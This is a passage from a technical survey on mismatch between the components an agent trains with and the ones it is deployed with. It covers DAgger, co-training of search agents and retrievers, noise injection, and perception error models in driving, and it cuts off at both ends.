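5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

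With enough data and enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If ε is 1%, u is 2 and there are 100 steps, the middle term is 2.

The guarantee assumes that the expert can label any situation the agent reaches and that some policy can copy the expert well in all those situations. The learning method must also be *no-regret*, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Finally, mistakes must be recoverable, because if one error can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

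Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a simple controller that steered from screen images. When the controller learned only from the expert's laps, it did not improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, it stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the idea to software-engineering agents by mixing a teacher model's actions into the student's runs. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better this way than with plain imitation, reinforcement learning or distillation on their own runs.

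In a pipeline, step 2 means running the agent with the component it will have in deployment. The expert also has to work from the same reports as the agent, or the agent has to learn from rewards instead. An expert who knows the true condition of each casting would ship or scrap it immediately without ordering a check, so an agent that copied this expert would never learn to check.

### Retraining the component on the agent's data

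*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) extended DAgger to a learned component, a *dynamics model* that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner uses the model to choose actions with low predicted cost. A model fitted once to a fixed dataset is least reliable where data are scarce, and if it underestimates the cost of those states, the planner will steer towards them.

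In each round of their method, half of the new data comes from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's flights. The team then refits the model to all the data so far and computes a new policy. The data needs no separate labeling because the observed next state is the label.

Let c(π) be the largest ratio between how often policy π takes an action in some state and how often the exploration data contain that combination. If the model is fitted only once, the learned policy π̂ costs more than any other policy π′ by at most

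planning error + ½ (c(π̂) + c(π′)) × H × model error

where H grows with the length of the task and the range of costs. Nobody knows c(π̂) in advance, and it can be arbitrarily large. With repeated data collection, the limit for the best policy found becomes

planning error + c(π′) × H × model error

where both errors are averages over the rounds. The term for the learned policy has gone. The exploration data still have to cover a good policy π′, and some model has to fit all the collected data well. Talvitie, in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, adds that the promise holds only if the planner is nearly optimal, which is rare in complex problems. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) later gave algorithms with tighter bounds that also need less computation for planning.

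In simulated helicopter hovering, Ross and Bagnell's method found a good policy with each of three sources of exploration data, while fitting the model a single time worked with only one of them. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell therefore keep an even split between exploration data and data from the current policy, because otherwise the current policy's data could far outnumber the rest, and the model would fit only what that policy already does.

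### Three ways to train both models

The planner in that method recomputes its policy each time. When the agent is also a trained model, a team has to decide how to combine the agent's training with the component's.

In *alternating training*, developers freeze the component and train the agent. They then freeze the agent, run it to collect new inputs, label those inputs and train the component on them. This cycle can repeat several times. Each model trains with a fixed version of the other, but that version changes at the start of every phase.

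*Joint gradient training* updates both models in one step. The team runs the whole pipeline on an example, measures the loss on the final decision and calculates how a small change in each weight of either model would affect that loss. This requires continuous outputs such as probabilities or embeddings. The calculation doesn't work through discrete outputs, such as the label "cracked" or a choice of five passages, but both models can still learn from a shared reward by reinforcement learning.

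The third scheme refreshes the component while the agent trains. At intervals, the team mixes the agent's latest inputs with older ones and briefly trains the component on them for its usual task, such as telling cracked castings from sound ones. The agent's reward does not affect the component directly.

### Alternating training: Agentic-R

*Agentic-R* alternates between training a search agent and training its retriever. The agent trains first, using a general-purpose retriever called E5 and reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. It then answers the training questions again, and its queries become training data for the retriever.

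A query in the middle of a search has no reference answer, so the team constructed its own training signal. The retriever proposes 20 passages for each query. A larger language model scores each passage from 0 to 100 for how well it answers the query. The agent also continues its search once from each passage, to test whether it reaches the correct final answer. Passages that led to a correct answer rank first, and the relevance score breaks ties. If the top passage led to a correct answer and scored at least 60, the retriever learns to prefer it to the others. If not, the team discards the query. Leaving out the relevance score lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and leaving out the final-answer test lowered it by 1.1.

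The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Agent | With E5 | With the first trained retriever | With the second trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (trained with E5) | 39.6 | 42.3 | – |
| Second agent (trained with the first trained retriever) | 41.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 |

The successive updates therefore added 2.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. A third round lowered the score slightly.

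This is also part of a train-by-test grid. Replacing the second agent's retriever with E5 lowers the second agent's score by 2.4 points and the first agent's by 2.6. If the second agent had come to depend on its own retriever, its score should have dropped more than the first agent's. With E5, the second agent still beats the first, which trained on E5, so the mismatch loss is negative. The gains seem to come from a better retriever and a better agent, not from a closer fit between the two. If the second agent continued from the first one's weights, its extra training may also have contributed.

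Most of the retriever's benefit carried over to other agents. The second trained retriever beat E5 by 3.3 points with the agent trained alongside it, and by 2.0 and 2.3 points with R1-Searcher and SimpleDeepSearcher, which other teams had trained. Excluding Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions and produced widely varying scores, it also beat the first trained retriever by a similar margin with all three agents, 0.3 to 0.5 points.

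A variant of the retriever that also received the agent's earlier queries from the same search was less reusable. Adding these queries lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with the retriever's own agent and by 2.8 points with R1-Searcher, which then did worse than with E5. Agents differ in how they develop a search over several queries, so a retriever that reads the whole sequence may become fitted to one agent's way of searching.

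### Updating both at once

*CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a search agent and one part of its retrieval system, the ranker, at the same time. A frozen retriever finds 50 passages, and the ranker, a language model, chooses five for the agent to read. The ranker's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether a passage containing that answer ranks near the top.

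The reinforcement-learning method compares several outputs for the same input, but the agent writes different queries in each attempt, so the ranker rarely gets the same input twice. Zeng and colleagues therefore group queries for the same question if their wording largely overlaps. The system scored 0.568 on word overlap with the reference answer, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.553 for an agent trained with a frozen ranker. It scored 0.549 without the grouping and 0.552 without the check on ranking, so training both together was no better than freezing the ranker unless the ranker had a clear training signal of its own. With a smaller ranker, training collapsed. Zeng and colleagues did not test the trained ranker with other agents, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better ranking and how much from a closer fit between the ranker and this agent.

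*A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes a system that plans how to rearrange stacked blocks from pictures of them. For each block, a perception network gives the probability that it rests on each of the other blocks or on the table. The planner uses gradients to adjust the probabilities of possible moves until the predicted arrangement matches the goal, and the same gradients can adjust the perception network.

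On 100 tasks with clear images, the system found a valid plan every time, with or without updates to perception. When Wei and AbdAlmageed blurred the images, the system found 83 valid plans with the updates and 59 with perception frozen. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The network's weights changed only while the system was planning for the images it was given, and the network never trained on a set of blurred images beforehand. The planner starts from scratch on each task, so there is no agent with a learned policy that could be mismatched. The result therefore shows that feedback from a task can correct a component's errors, but not that joint training reduces mismatch loss. A network trained on blurred images beforehand might have done as well.

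Such feedback can also mislead training, because the planning loss can fall without any improvement in the plan if the network starts to represent the blocks as closer to the goal. Wei and AbdAlmageed limit this with a penalty for moving away from the network's original perception.

### How much should a refreshed component remember?

In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a component that keeps learning during deployment. In a simulated task, a planner pushes an object towards a goal, using a model that predicts the result of each action. The true result of each push provides a new label. The table shows success rates for an object shape absent from the original training data.

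| Version of the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 24.7% |
| Updated after each short series of actions, reset after each episode | 48.7% |
| Trained on 100 earlier episodes, then frozen | 55.3% |
| Both kinds of update | 77.3% |

Never resetting the fast updates lowered success by 12.2 points compared with resetting them. Some of the model's errors were specific to one episode, and correcting for them hurt performance in the next. Other errors recurred, and correcting those required data from many episodes. For an agent in training, this suggests refreshing the component on a broad mixture of recent and older data, as Ross and Bagnell did, not just on the last few runs.

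### Moving targets and co-adaptation

When the agent and the component are trained together, each adapts to a model that is also changing. The agent may learn to work around an error that the component's next update removes, or the component may adapt to queries that the agent soon stops writing.

Training the agent and the component together can make performance worse. In *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), one language model, the Engineer, writes a harness that a second model, the Solver, uses to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. When Wu and colleagues trained the two in long alternating phases, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

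To find the cause, Wu and colleagues tested one saved harness with two versions of the Solver. The earlier Solver succeeded on 82.5% of tasks without the harness and 78.5% with it. The later one succeeded on 48.0% without it and 31.0% with it. Success with the harness fell by 47.5 points between versions. The Solver's own decline accounts for 34.5 of those points, and the other 13.0 came from the unchanged harness doing more harm to the later version. In one task, a programming error kept the harness from detecting that a sponge was already clean, so it repeatedly sent the Solver back to clean it. The earlier Solver finished the task anyway, but the later one ran out of turns, although it finished when run without the harness. They suspect that poor guidance during training also caused part of the Solver's own decline, but the comparison cannot confirm this.

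Updating both models from the same attempts avoided the collapse but on its own brought no benefit. It reached a success rate of 88.5%, compared with 89.5% for training the Solver without a harness and 90.5% for training it with a frozen Engineer. Adding four measures to coordinate the updates raised success to 97.0%. For example, the Solver got three updates for every two of the Engineer's, and past attempts counted for less if the partner model had since become less likely to act as it did in them.

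*Co-adaptation* is a different risk, because the agent and component may perform very well together. Suppose the factory trains its classifier and agent jointly, with the agent's return as the only signal. The classifier could learn to report "cracked" for sound castings and "sound" for cracked ones, while the agent learns to ship castings reported as cracked. The return is the same as with the usual meanings, so nothing in training corrects the swap. But the classifier would mislead anyone else who used it, and the agent would ship cracked castings if paired with an ordinary classifier.

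A partner that never changes can also make an agent too specialised. In *NestRL* (2026), a paper on human-AI teamwork, agents trained with unchanging partners succeeded 95% of the time with such partners but much less often with partners that adapted to them.

Joint training can also bring back in-sample outputs. *Agentic-R* took its training questions from the same two datasets in every round, so its first trained retriever had probably learned which passages led to correct answers on many of the questions the second agent trained on. The second agent still beat the first with each of the two retrievers that both agents used, so any harm was smaller than the benefit. Collecting new examples in every round avoids the problem. Training the retriever on one half of a fixed set of questions and the agent on the other half also works, but swapping the halves in the next round would make the outputs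 in-sample again unless the retriever restarted from its original weights.

### When does joint training reduce mismatch?

Joint training reduces mismatch if the agent finishes its training with the component it will have in deployment, and if that component has learned from the kinds of input the agent now gives it. Alternating training can fail the first condition when the component is updated after the agent's last round. In *Agentic-R*, the final agent trained with the first trained retriever but then used the second, and the change happened to help. Training the agent once more with the final component frozen, on examples that component has not seen, would remove this mismatch.

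The component is more likely to stay useful to other agents if it keeps its own training signal, such as relevance scores or true labels, and if its training data include older inputs or inputs from several agents. The two models are more likely to depend on each other if they are trained only on a shared final reward, or if they communicate through embeddings, which have no fixed meaning. A team that always deploys them together may accept this dependence until it wants to replace one of them.

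Teams can test for dependence by saving versions of both models throughout training and trying every combination. Wu and colleagues did this for their successful run. The harness from a third of the way through training gave 95.0% success with both the Solver from the same point and the final Solver. The final harness gave 95.0% with the earlier Solver and 96.5% with the final one, so the two models had improved together and still worked well with each other's older versions.

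## Can degraded outputs in training prepare the agent?

Cross-fitting and co-training both involve running the component, or copies of it, while the agent trains. Sometimes this isn't possible, because the component is too slow or expensive for millions of training queries, or because the team hasn't chosen it yet. The team can still use *noise injection*, which means deliberately degrading good outputs, such as ground truth or a stronger component's reports.

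The simplest way to degrade outputs is to add random noise, such as reversing a fixed share of the classifier's reports. A learned error model is more realistic because it predicts what the component would output in each situation, including its mistakes. The noise can also follow a schedule that starts with good outputs and gradually makes them worse.

A team that can run the deployed component on its training data may not need artificial noise. *EMPIRE* (2026) describes a system that forecasts hand movements using a planner and a motion generator that follows the plan. Training the generator on the planner's predictions instead of the true plans lowered its average error from 90.2 to 84.5 millimetres, without extra training compute.

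### How much noise, and what kind?

Suppose the factory has only the 98% classifier for training but expects to deploy a weaker one. If the factory reverses a random share f of the reports, their accuracy falls to 0.98 − 0.96f. With 4% reversed, the accuracy is 94.2%, and the agent learns to trust every report, as it would without noise. With 5% reversed, the accuracy is 93.2%, and the agent learns to check every casting. Imitating the 85% classifier exactly would require reversing about 13.5%, but the agent would still learn to check every casting.

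A team that doesn't know how good the deployed component will be can vary the noise between training runs. Suppose each run uses either the 98% or the 85% classifier, with equal probability. The average accuracy is 91.5%, which is too low to trust, so the agent should start by checking the classifier's reports. If six checks in a row confirm them, the classifier is probably the better one, and its next report has a 94.1% chance of being right, which is just enough to trust it. An agent with a memory can learn this policy if the noise rate varies between runs, but not if it is fixed.

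How well a policy does depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent, as well as on their average rate. With the 85% classifier, the agent could earn 0.71 by ordering a second X-ray and trusting two matching reports. That figure assumed independent errors, which generic noise also produces. But a classifier could also be 85% accurate if it always misread 5% of castings, however often it saw them, and made independent errors on the rest. Two matching reports would then be right only 92.6% of the time, and the policy would earn 0.54, less than the 0.70 from checking every casting.

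Errors that persist over time cause the same problem in driving. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a random 15% of video frames, the chance that it misses five frames in a row is less than 1 in 10,000, so a planner that remembers recent frames is fairly safe. Remembering recent frames does not help if the detector instead misses 15% of pedestrians for as long as they stand in shadow.

*Shift & Drift* (2026) measured the effect of persistence, but it disturbed the car's motion rather than its perception. Two planners trained by imitation lost about 10 points more when the disturbances persisted over time than when they were independent from moment to moment. Both planners had already practiced recovering from disturbed positions during training.

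Errors can also depend on the situation. Suppose 80% of castings have thin walls, and the classifier is right about 99% of those but only 79% of the thick-walled ones, for an average accuracy of 95%. An agent trained with random 5% errors learns to trust every report and earns 0.75. An agent that can see the type of casting and trains on realistic errors learns to check only the thick-walled ones and earns 0.90.

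### Learned models of a detector's errors

Researchers on automated driving use *perception error models*. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines such a model as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true environment and ε is the error that sensing and perception add. In the simplest models, ε is random noise or a constant bias. A learned model can make ε depend on the scene.

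Ju, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a model could replace a detector in training. In *Perception Imitation*, the imitator receives a map with the true positions of all vehicles and the areas hidden from the car's laser scanner, and predicts the boxes a particular detector would output. They trained it only on scenes the detector had not trained on, which avoided in-sample outputs.

They then used reinforcement learning to train planners on a simulated ring road with many obstacles, and tested every planner with the actual detector. The table shows average rewards over 500 drives, where the reward is in effect the distance driven before a collision.

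| Detector | Trained on ground truth | Trained on the actual detector | Trained on imitated outputs | Trained on an older imitator's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 209 | 267 | 237 | 104 |
| PVRCNN | 212 | 290 | 247 | 124 |
| CenterPoint | 217 | 273 | 271 | 112 |

The difference between the first two columns of rewards is the mismatch loss from training on ground truth, which is 56 to 78 points, or between a fifth and just over a quarter of the reward with matched training. The detectors found 86% to 98% of objects, so fairly infrequent errors were enough to cause this loss. The new imitator removed a little under half of the loss for two detectors and almost all of it for CenterPoint.

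Training on a poor error model can increase the mismatch. Planners trained with the older imitator, from 2020, did much worse than those trained on ground truth, and Ju and colleagues suggest that these planners had not learned properly. The older imitator's boxes also matched the detectors' boxes less well than the true boxes did. Under a strict overlap standard, the older imitator's boxes scored 31% to 43%, the true boxes 62% to 72%, and the new imitator's 68% to 73%, although the true boxes were scored slightly differently.

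Ju and colleagues also tried simpler noise models, which dropped vehicles at random at the detector's actual miss rate and shifted the remaining boxes. These scored only 3% to 8% for overlap, so matching the average miss rate was far from enough to imitate the detector. The researchers did not train any planners on this noise. The laser data in the planning experiment were also simulated, so the detectors' errors may differ from those on real roads.

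Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model, *EMPERROR*, from real recordings and three camera-based detectors. For each scene, it draws a random error pattern and produces all the boxes at once, so it can reproduce errors that affect several parked cars together or make one car appear as two. For the detector DETR3D, it matched the typical position errors about nine times more closely than noise with a fixed distribution did.

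They used it to test planners, each trained on one detector's outputs. For each scene, they searched for an error pattern that was plausible under the model but would cause a collision. For one detector, the collision rate rose from 3.4% with the most likely errors to 6.2% with the errors found by the search. The errors that caused collisions were no larger than DETR3D's usual ones, so the harm came from how they combined in a particular scene.

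Matched training therefore left these planners vulnerable to rare combinations of errors. Hanselmann and colleagues did not train planners on the harmful patterns. Doing so might help, but it would also make rare errors look common, which could make the planner too cautious.

An error model needs data from conditions like those in deployment. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a low-compute version of a detector with the full version. An error profile fitted to 46,469 objects from another driving dataset predicted that the two versions would differ by 34 percentage points in the share of objects they found, but the measured difference was 12 points.

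Recent driving experiments have tested planners with real detectors or full perception systems, but have not compared training inputs. Look ran sixteen textbook planners on UniAD's perception, and nine drove better than UniAD's own planner, which had learned to drive with that perception. Realistic training inputs alone therefore do not make a good planner. Zhu and colleagues improved three detectors by adapting them to a new vehicle. A rule-based planner then succeeded more often with all three, and a learned planner with two of them. The older rewards reported by Ju and colleagues are more direct evidence about training on imperfect perception.

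### NoisyAgent: noise for agents that use tools

In NoisyAgent, a training method from Chen and colleagues, a second language model corrupts what the agent receives during simulated customer-service tasks and errands. Some tool calls return an error, an incomplete result, false or inconsistent information, or a lot of irrelevant detail. The simulated users may be vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant information, but what they need stays the same, so the reward still fits the task.

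The agent attempts each task dozens of times, and at most half of the attempts are noisy. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the actions from attempts that did better than average. It subtracts the average reward r̄ from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation σ:

advantage = (r − r̄) / σ

NoisyAgent calculates r̄ and σ separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and 75% of the clean attempts and 25% of the noisy ones succeed. If both groups shared the same r̄ and σ, every success would get an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The average advantage of the noisy attempts would then be −0.5, so training would discourage whatever the agent does in noisy conditions, even if nothing else would have worked better. With separate values, a noisy success gets +1.73 and a noisy failure −0.58, so the average advantage of the noisy attempts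 is zero.

Training starts without noise. For each type of noise, Chen and colleagues track the gap between the success rates of clean and noisy attempts. When the gap falls below 0.05, they make that noise more severe and apply it to more attempts. The rule has a weakness, because the gap is also small when the agent fails at nearly everything. If only 4% of clean attempts succeed, the gap cannot exceed 0.04, however badly the agent copes with noise.

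The table shows success rates for the model with 8 billion parameters. The clean-trained agent used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without noise.

| Tasks | Clean-trained, noisy test | Noise-trained, noisy test | Clean-trained, clean test | Noise-trained, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8% | 36.4% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Airline | 32.5% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Telecom | 34.4% | 38.4% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
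| Food delivery | 16.0% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 22.3% |
| In-store services | 15.0% | 16.3% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Travel | 2.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Training with noise raised the success rate by an average of 3.8 points in noisy tests and 1.3 points in clean ones. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points. Some of the individual differences are small, and the four repetitions of each test do not measure how much results vary between training runs. But the noise-trained agent did better in every comparison for both models.

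On retail tasks, the clean-trained agent lost 14.7 points in noisy conditions, and training with noise recovered 4.6 of them. Mismatch therefore accounts for less than a third of the drop, whereas it accounted for all of it on food delivery.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and retested the smaller model on food delivery. Mixing clean and noisy attempts mattered far more than increasing the difficulty of the noise during training. Keeping the difficulty fixed lowered success in noisy tests only from 21.5% to 20.0%. Applying noise to every attempt lowered it to 13.3%, which is worse than training without noise (16.0%) and little better than not training at all (11.8%). It also lowered success in clean tests to 14.8%.

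### Does the agent learn to handle unfamiliar errors?

The noisy tests came from Wang and colleagues' AgentNoiseBench, and eight of NoisyAgent's twelve authors also worked on that benchmark. NoisyAgent's training covers every kind of tool noise in the benchmark, and three of the benchmark's five kinds of user noise have the same names in both papers. The noise-trained and clean-trained agents both trained on tasks from the two task sets used to build the noisy tests, so the comparison between them is fair.

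A different language model wrote the noise for training, so the agent had not simply learned one model's way of writing errors. But the evidence mainly covers kinds of error the agent saw in training. A stricter experiment would leave one kind, such as misleading results, out of training and then test the agent on it.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues came closer to this, because their model became better at recovering from failed tool calls although its training included none. But failed tool calls are easier to notice than a classifier's wrong reports.

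Other methods teach recovery from a fixed list of failures. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts failures from seven classes into recorded tool use and has GPT-5 write recoveries, which become training examples. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) trains agents to diagnose and repair failed calls, and reports better accuracy on multi-turn tasks. It acknowledges that deployed agents may encounter errors it was not designed to cover, including noisy tool outputs and partial outages.

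### ZeroSearch: search results that gradually get worse

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents without a search engine. In *ZeroSearch*, a language model simulates Google by writing five short documents for each query. To make these realistic, they first collected real search results, had a language model label each one as useful or noisy, and trained the simulator on the labeled results. One word in the simulator's prompt determines whether it writes useful or noisy documents. The prompt also contains the question and its correct answer.

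The probability of noisy documents at step i of m rises from pₛ to pₑ:

pᵢ = pₛ + (pₑ − pₛ) (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

With b = 4, the paper's setting, the noise increases slowly at first. If it rises from 0 to 50%, it is about 17% halfway through training and 30% after three-quarters. The agent can therefore learn to search and format its answers before most of the noise is added.

They compared this schedule with a constant 50% chance of noise and tested all the agents with Google. The schedule raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 32.6% to 34.5% for one small model, and from 34.8% to 36.1% for another. These gains are modest, and the second model did worse with the schedule on three of the seven question sets. The schedule and the constant rate may also have differed in the total amount of noise. We can't tell from this comparison whether noise helped, because it did not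 include an agent trained only on useful documents.

The quality of the simulator mattered more. The first model scored 30.5% after training with a simulator of 3 billion parameters, 33.5% with 7 billion and 34.5% with 14 billion. Training with Google itself gave 32.8%, so training with the best simulator worked slightly better than matched training. Sun and colleagues attribute this to their control over document quality. Simulators that were prompted but not trained on real results gave scores 1 to 3 points lower at every size.

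Good results with the simulator do not fully carry over to real search. In *CuSearch*, which used the same kind of simulator, the gain from a better training method was less than half as large with a real search engine as with the simulator.

One possible reason is that the simulator's errors are too independent. If each query has a separate chance of returning noisy documents, an agent that gets a bad result can search again. With a 50% chance of noise, three searches all fail only one time in eight. A real search engine tends to return the same wrong page for similar queries. *CuSearch* favours practice runs with many searches, so its agents would benefit especially from independent errors. The paper also notes that repeated searches bring more new evidence with the simulator, but its experiments cannot separate this from other differences between the two settings.

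### When noise does harm

Training with noise can make an agent too cautious, like the factory agent that keeps checking every casting even with the 98% classifier. NoisyAgent shows no sign of this problem, since its success rates in clean tests rose and it made slightly fewer tool calls.

Training with degraded outputs can also make learning slower and less stable, as it did in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* when 10% of tool calls failed. The paper's explanation is that the agents completed too few tasks to get a reliable reward. With a 10% failure rate, a task with ten tool calls has only a 35% chance of avoiding any failures.

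The problem is worse for training methods that compare several attempts at the same task, because the agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. If noise lowers the success rate from 20% to 5%, the chance that 16 attempts all fail rises from 3% to 44%. This may not fully explain why NoisyAgent did so badly with noise in every attempt. The untrained model succeeded on 11.8% of noisy delivery tasks and 13.8% of clean ones, so noise had not made successes much rarer at the start, unless the training noise was harsher than the test noise.

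The reward becomes misleading if noise makes a task unsolvable. Suppose the factory's noise program corrupts some manual checks as well as the classifier's reports. If the reports are 85% accurate, the agent earns 0.25 by trusting them. It earns less by checking once the noise spoils more than 9% of the checks, so it learns to trust the reports, even though the noise was meant to teach it to check them. In deployment, where the checks work, it earns 0.25 instead of the 0.70 it would earn by checking.

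A search agent faces the same problem if every document it can find is wrong. It can then earn a reward only by answering from memory, so training encourages it to ignore its search results. Wang and colleagues therefore require that each task in AgentNoiseBench remain solvable after they add noise. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that one training method, *PALADIN*, does not control whether its scenarios can still be solved. For the factory, keeping tasks solvable would mean corrupting only the classifier's reports and leaving the manual checks accurate.

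## When is it better to train on the strong component anyway?

Matched training has a drawback that does not appear in the factory example. A weak component can make rewards a less reliable measure of which actions were good. A search agent may write an excellent query but earn nothing because the retriever returns useless passages, then earn the full reward on the next question by guessing the answer. An agent trained with a better retriever may learn to search so much more skilfully that, even with the weak retriever, it does better than an agent trained on the weak one.

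### How a weak component weakens the learning signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a related problem, in which the program that scores an agent's answers makes mistakes. Let D be the chance that a good attempt earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does. In training that compares several attempts at the same task, the share p of bad attempts changes at the rate

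dp/dt = −η (D/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If D is positive, errors in scoring slow down learning but do not change where it ends. If D is zero, learning stops, and if D is negative, the bad attempts take over. When the team added artificial scoring errors to the training of a small model on Python programming tasks, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of D, as predicted.

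A weak retriever can lower D even if the scoring is perfect. Suppose an agent that searches carefully finds the answer 80% of the time with a strong retriever and 35% of the time with a weak one, while an agent that guesses is right 20% of the time with either. D falls from 0.60 to 0.15. If half the attempts are careful, learning starts about 3.6 times more slowly with the weak retriever. More training cannot always make up for this, because search agents often get worse when they train for too long.

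But a low D can also be accurate information. If the deployed retriever is just as weak, searching really does pay off less often, and the agent should learn that. The measured mismatch loss is therefore the difference between two costs:

mismatch loss = cost of a policy fitted to the wrong component − cost of learning from a poorer signal

Training on the strong component is better when the weak-trained agent falls further short of the best policy for the weak component than the strong-trained agent does. In that case, the mismatch loss is negative.

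In the factory, the second cost is close to zero. With the 98% classifier, trusting a report earns 0.20 more than checking, and with the 85% one it earns 0.45 less. The difference reaches two standard errors after about 50 trusted reports in the first case and 65 in the second. With a 93% classifier it takes about 2,600, but the wrong policy then earns only 0.05 less per casting.

### Training with four search engines

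Jin and colleagues trained the same language model four times, with the same questions and the same collection of Wikipedia passages but a different search engine each time. One engine returned random passages. Another, BM25, ranked passages by the words they shared with the query. The other two compared learned embeddings from E5, one exactly and one with a faster approximation that misses some of the best matches. Each query returned three passages.

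The table shows averages over seven sets of test questions, with each agent using the engine it trained with. Recall is the share of relevant results that the engine found.

| Engine | Recall | Correct answers | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0% | 24.1% | to stop searching |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | to search more and more |
| Approximate E5 | 26.1% | 37.9% | to search sparingly |
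| Exact E5 | 30.4% | 43.0% | to search sparingly |

The agent trained with random passages learned not to search, which is the right policy when the search engine is useless. Jin and colleagues did not test it with a working engine, where not searching would probably have hurt its performance.

The BM25 agent learned to make up for poor results by sending more queries, but this does not always work. When asked which member of the Hells Angels had stabbed someone at a 1969 rock concert, the E5 agent found the right article with its first search. Given the same question, the BM25 agent identified the concert, rephrased its query twice, got the same irrelevant passage about the Rolling Stones both times, and gave a wrong answer.

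Which retriever is weaker also depends on the questions. BM25 had the lower recall overall, but on HotpotQA the agent with BM25 scored 40.4%, compared with 37.2% for the agent with approximate E5.

These scores are only the diagonal of a train-by-test grid, so they do not show which agent is best for a given engine.

### What the cross-engine test supports

Jin and colleagues then tested the BM25 agent and both E5 agents with each other's engines and with Google Search. To limit Google's fees, they used only 512 questions: 125 from Bamboogle, which requires combining facts; 198 from GPQA-Diamond, which covers advanced science; and 189 from SimpleQA, which asks for single facts.

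With BM25, the agent trained on exact E5 scored 31.2%, 31.3% and 24.9% on the three sets. The agent trained on BM25 itself scored 28.0%, 27.3% and 24.3%. Pooling the three sets gives this grid:

| Engine in training | Tested with BM25 | Tested with approximate E5 | Tested with exact E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Approximate E5 | 27.3% | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| Exact E5 | 28.9% | 28.5% | 31.3% |

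When BM25 replaces exact E5, the information loss is 4.9 points and the mismatch loss is −2.5 points. The mismatch loss is negative because the agent trained with exact E5 answered 13 more questions correctly than the agent trained with BM25 when both used BM25.

That lead could easily be due to chance. If the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 2.0 points. Each agent also comes from a single training run, and if runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error rises to 3.4. The result would still be compatible with a true mismatch loss of 4 points.

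Only one of the three sets tests the mismatch, because BM25 was clearly worse than exact E5 only on Bamboogle. Averaged over the three agents, the scores with BM25 and exact E5 were 27.7% and 42.9% on Bamboogle, 25.4% and 25.9% on SimpleQA, and 29.5% with both on GPQA. On Bamboogle with BM25, the strong-trained agent led by four questions out of 125, or 3.2 points, and each agent's score has a standard error of about 4 points.

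So the experiment shows no penalty for training on the strong engine, but it is too small to show that strong training is better.

Other comparisons of training engines also found modest or mixed effects, although they used live web search, usually the stronger engine, as the deployed engine. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images. After one pass through the training data, the version trained with Google beat the version trained with a local copy of Wikipedia by 1.9 points in tests with Google, but its tool calls took 13 times as long.

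*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents from another project, ASearcher. One was trained on local Wikipedia and the other on the live web. When both searched local Wikipedia, the locally trained agent scored 56.6% and the web-trained agent 54.6%. On the live web, the web-trained agent did better on one set of hard questions (38.8% against 26.2%) and worse on another (32% against 43%).

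### Why search agents may lose little from mismatch

Even the strong engine, exact E5, often failed in training. Its average recall was only 30%, so its agent had plenty of practice with useless results. The factory agent, by contrast, gets a wrong report from the 98%-accurate classifier only once in 50 castings.

A search agent can also read the passages it retrieves, and one about the wrong subject is often easier to recognise than a wrong report from the classifier. But reading doesn't always protect the agent. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, models did worse with misleading passages than with no search results.

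Finally, the agent can usually search again. When it can't, a mismatch can lower its score substantially. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, an agent trained with the Search-R1 algorithm and a limit of eight search turns scored 44.3% under that limit, but only 21.0% under a limit of four. An agent trained with a limit of four scored 49.5% under that same limit, so the mismatch loss was 28.5 points. The first agent averaged four turns when allowed eight, so the lower limit probably ended many of its runs before it had answered.

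The agent trained with another algorithm, GiGPO, under the eight-turn limit averaged only 1.4 turns, and reducing the limit to four made no difference to its score. The lower limit hurt only policies that depended on the extra turns.

### When training rewards lucky guesses

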